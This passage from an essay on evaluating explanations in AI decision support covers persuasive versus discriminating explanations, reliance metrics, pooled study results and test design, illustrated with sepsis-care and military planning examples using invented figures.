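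The persuasive explanation might also get higher ratings in a survey. Doctors who accept 97 recommendations out of 100 presumably trust the system and may be very satisfied with it. Hoffman and colleagues note that some people think an explanation is good even when its reasoning has gaps. They also describe trust as a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, which can collapse when the AI makes a mistake no human would make. A single rating can't separate the parts of this mixture. A designer would want doctors to trust the 80 right recommendations and not the 20 wrong ones, and the simplest way to check would be to look at which ones they accepted.

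Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total is:

$$\text{harm} = k \times (\text{wrong accepted}) + (\text{right rejected})$$

When k is 5, the harm is 88 with the recommendation alone, 97 with the persuasive explanation, 56 with the discriminating one and 100 with automatic acceptance. When k is 2, the harm is 40 with the recommendation alone, with the persuasive explanation and with automatic acceptance. So the persuasive explanation is worse than no explanation if following bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice. A designer who chooses k after seeing the results can make the persuasive explanation look better or worse than no explanation, so the hospital should fix k beforehand.

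### What an explanation could add

A gain of three or eight decisions is hard to judge without knowing the largest possible gain. Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation that help with this. In the example, suppose stopping is the right choice for 60 of the 100 patients, and the best possible use of all the information about each patient would give 92 correct decisions.

| Value | What it compares | In the example |
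|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The best possible use of the information, and making the same choice for everyone | 92 − 60 = 32 |
| Human-complementary | The best possible use of the information, and the best use of the doctors' decisions made without the explanation | 92 − 76 = 16 |
| Behavioural | The doctors' scores with and without the explanation | 84 − 76 = 8 |

The designer can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation. If stopping were right for 91 of the 100 patients, even a perfect explanation could add almost nothing to a policy of always stopping. If the doctors already scored 90 with the recommendation alone, an explanation could improve only two decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest piloting the task without explanations. In the example, the discriminating explanation produces half of the 16 additional correct decisions that are possible, and the persuasive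 one produces three.

Guo and colleagues tried their method on two earlier experiments. In the one with hotel reviews, people judged poorly without explanations, so they had plenty of room to improve, and the explanations helped. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people weren't already using, and none of them changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this, though they applied it after the results were in.

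The theory implies that a perfect reasoner who has the patient's record and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it contains no new information. Jessica Hullman explains in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that such explanations can still help because people don't extract everything from what they see. A doctor with five minutes may not notice that the patient's oxygen has gone from 2 litres to 6, although both readings are in front of her. Other explanations add information, such as how often the AI has been right about similar patients.

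The doctor may also know things that the record leaves out, such as the colour of the man's skin. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether the record and the doctors' decisions together predict the right answer better than the record alone. If they do, the doctors know something extra, and the best possible score has to allow for it.

Their examples each involve a single decision. An expectancy that has no effect on a decision at 22:00 may still prevent a disaster by changing the next one at 23:00, so a test of expectancies should score both decisions.

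### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

An agreement rate can hide the problem that a designer needs to fix. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance using only the cases where the person and the AI disagree:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{follows the AI} \mid \text{the AI's answer differs from her own})$$

Measuring this requires knowing what the doctors would answer without the AI. Suppose they would get 70 of the 100 cases right. In 58 cases both they and the AI are right, and in 8 both are wrong. That leaves 34 disagreements, in which the AI is right 22 times and the doctors 12 times. If the doctors always chose the right answer in these disagreements, they would follow the AI in 22, keep their own answer in 12, and score 58 + 22 + 12 = 92.

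If doctors keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the scores in the example break down like this:

| | Disagreements in which they followed the AI (of 34) | Best score possible at that rate | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 22 | 92 | 0 | 16 |
| Persuasive explanation | 31 | 83 | 9 | 4 |
| Discriminating explanation | 18 | 88 | 4 | 4 |

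With the recommendation alone, the doctors follow the AI exactly as often as they should but still lose 16 decisions, because they follow it in the wrong cases. A hospital that measured only how often they followed it would miss this problem. With the persuasive explanation, most of the loss comes from following the AI too often. The last column drops to 4 only because doctors who follow the AI 31 times out of 34 have few chances left to choose badly.

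The two losses need different remedies. Doctors who misjudge how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy on past cases. If they know its accuracy but can't tell which advice to reject, they need better information about each case, or a reason to think harder about it. The losses in the table are calculated as if a perfect judge could sort all 34 disagreements correctly. In practice some would be impossible to judge, so the real ceiling would be lower and the doctors' losses smaller.

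### What the pooled studies found

Most explanations tested in experiments have been far less useful than the discriminating one. Reviews that pool experiments usually measure effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A g of about 0.2 is small, and 0.5 is medium.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies comparing AI advice with and without explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, that would be about one extra correct decision in 100. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which wasn't significant, in those with a low risk. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples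 didn't differ significantly in their effects, and none of them covers expectancies or rival accounts. All the studies used tasks with right or wrong answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, although it did better than people without AI. The shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, which wasn't a significant difference.

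The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both when classifying birds and when spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone got 81% of the birds right, and with the AI they got 90%. They got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

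In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI such as language models, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That is encouraging, but it wouldn't distinguish the two explanations in the example, since a persuasive explanation of an accurate AI also raises people's scores. The analysis is also exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

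Explanations may have done so little because people need to see them turn out right or wrong several times before they know what to make of them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When they had explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, though the range of uncertainty included zero. No experiment in the set had varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

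If Berger and colleagues are right, a short test without feedback may underrate an explanation that doctors will use for years. Campaign staff may wait months for any feedback, so a test that gives it after every case would overrate an explanation meant for them.

### Few experts

A hospital may have nine consultants it can test, and a headquarters may have fewer. The navy's prototype had only eight teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each condition is roughly:

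$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In the example, detecting the rise in correct decisions from 76% to 84% takes about 390 decisions per condition. Detecting that doctors accept 50% of wrong recommendations instead of 80% takes about 36 wrong recommendations per condition, which nine doctors could cover by judging four each. They would also need to judge a similar number of right recommendations, so that the designer can see whether they have started rejecting everything. These numbers are minimums, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

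But half the recommendations would then be wrong, and doctors who notice will become more suspicious than they would be on the ward. Telling them the true proportion is fairer, but it doesn't remove the problem. A compromise is to make a quarter or a third of the recommendations wrong and accept a longer test. The designer can then apply the acceptance rates to the AI's usual accuracy, though the rates may have shifted.

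### No agreed right answer

When nobody knows the right dose or plan, a panel of experts can rate the options, as five did for the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians. Panel members should judge separately, without seeing the AI's advice or what happened to the patient. If four out of five would stop giving fluids, stopping could score 0.8 and continuing 0.2, which keeps the disagreement in the results.

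A panel can't recognise good advice that is new to all its members. A panel of chess experts would probably have marked some of AlphaZero's best moves as errors. Five consultants from one hospital may also share a local habit and mistake it for the right answer.

People may also agree on the facts but not on how bad each mistake is. Guo and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over a range of scoring rules. In the 100-decision example, the discriminating explanation does less harm than the persuasive one unless rejecting good advice is more than 2.25 times as bad as accepting bad advice. A hospital and its critics could disagree about the exact ratio and still agree on which explanation to use.

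Planting an error also avoids some of the disagreement, since experts who can't agree on the best plan may still agree that a particular one is dangerous. It would be better to change the record until the system makes the mistake itself, for example by adding a kidney-scan booking to the record of a patient with dry lungs, than to replace a sound recommendation with a bad one. The doctors would then see the explanation that the system gives for a real failure. If the designer substituted a bad recommendation, no faithful explanation of it would exist, because the system never produced it, and the designer would have to invent one.

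Testers can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. Testers should plant errors only in simulations, never in the care of real patients.

### Results that arrive months later

A military staff has to decide whether to use the AI's explanations before a campaign ends, so it can test them by replaying a past campaign. The replay should stop at each decision and give officers and the AI only what people knew at the time. Doctors can use the same method to replay the case of a patient whose kidneys took weeks to recover.

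The record shows how the original plan turned out, but if an officer chooses another, nobody knows what would have happened. Even the original result was partly luck. Officers may recognise a famous battle, and an AI system's training data may include it, so it is safer to test with obscure incidents and change the names and places. Officers are also under less pressure in a replay than in a real operation, because nobody will die if they are wrong.

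Designers can get an earlier result by testing whether experts notice when an expectancy fails. Suppose 24 doctors take over the man in septic shock at 22:00, and the simulation runs past 23:00 while his need for oxygen keeps rising. Half of them have seen the AI's recommendation alone, and half have also seen the expectancy and its deadline. With invented results:

| What the doctor noticed by 23:10 | Recommendation alone (of 12) | With the expectancy (of 12) |
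|---|---|---|
| His need for oxygen was still rising | 5 | 10 |
| His heart rhythm had changed | 9 | 6 |

The first row looks like a clear success, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time with so few doctors. The second row suggests that the expectancy may be drawing attention away from everything else, which a designer would have missed without including the rhythm change. The simulation also needs versions in which the patient's oxygen need settles as predicted, to catch doctors who abandon a good plan anyway.

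The doctor also has to act on what she notices, so the test should record what she does next and how long she takes. The method covers only the parts of a campaign plan that produce early signs.

### When an explanation is good enough

It is reasonable to call an explanation good enough for a particular decision and group of experts if:

- They do better with it than with the recommendation alone, on a payoff fixed in advance, and the margin of error excludes any harm that would matter.
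- They reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting so many right ones that the gain disappears.
- It does better than a placebo of the same length.
- The factors it cites have passed the altered-record check, including in cases where the system was wrong.
- When an expectancy fails, they notice and respond while they can still change course.
- Their decisions are better than the AI's alone on the same payoff, or the hospital or headquarters has another good reason to keep a person in charge.

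A new version of the AI may make different mistakes, so the hospital should repeat at least the wrong-recommendation cases after every major update.
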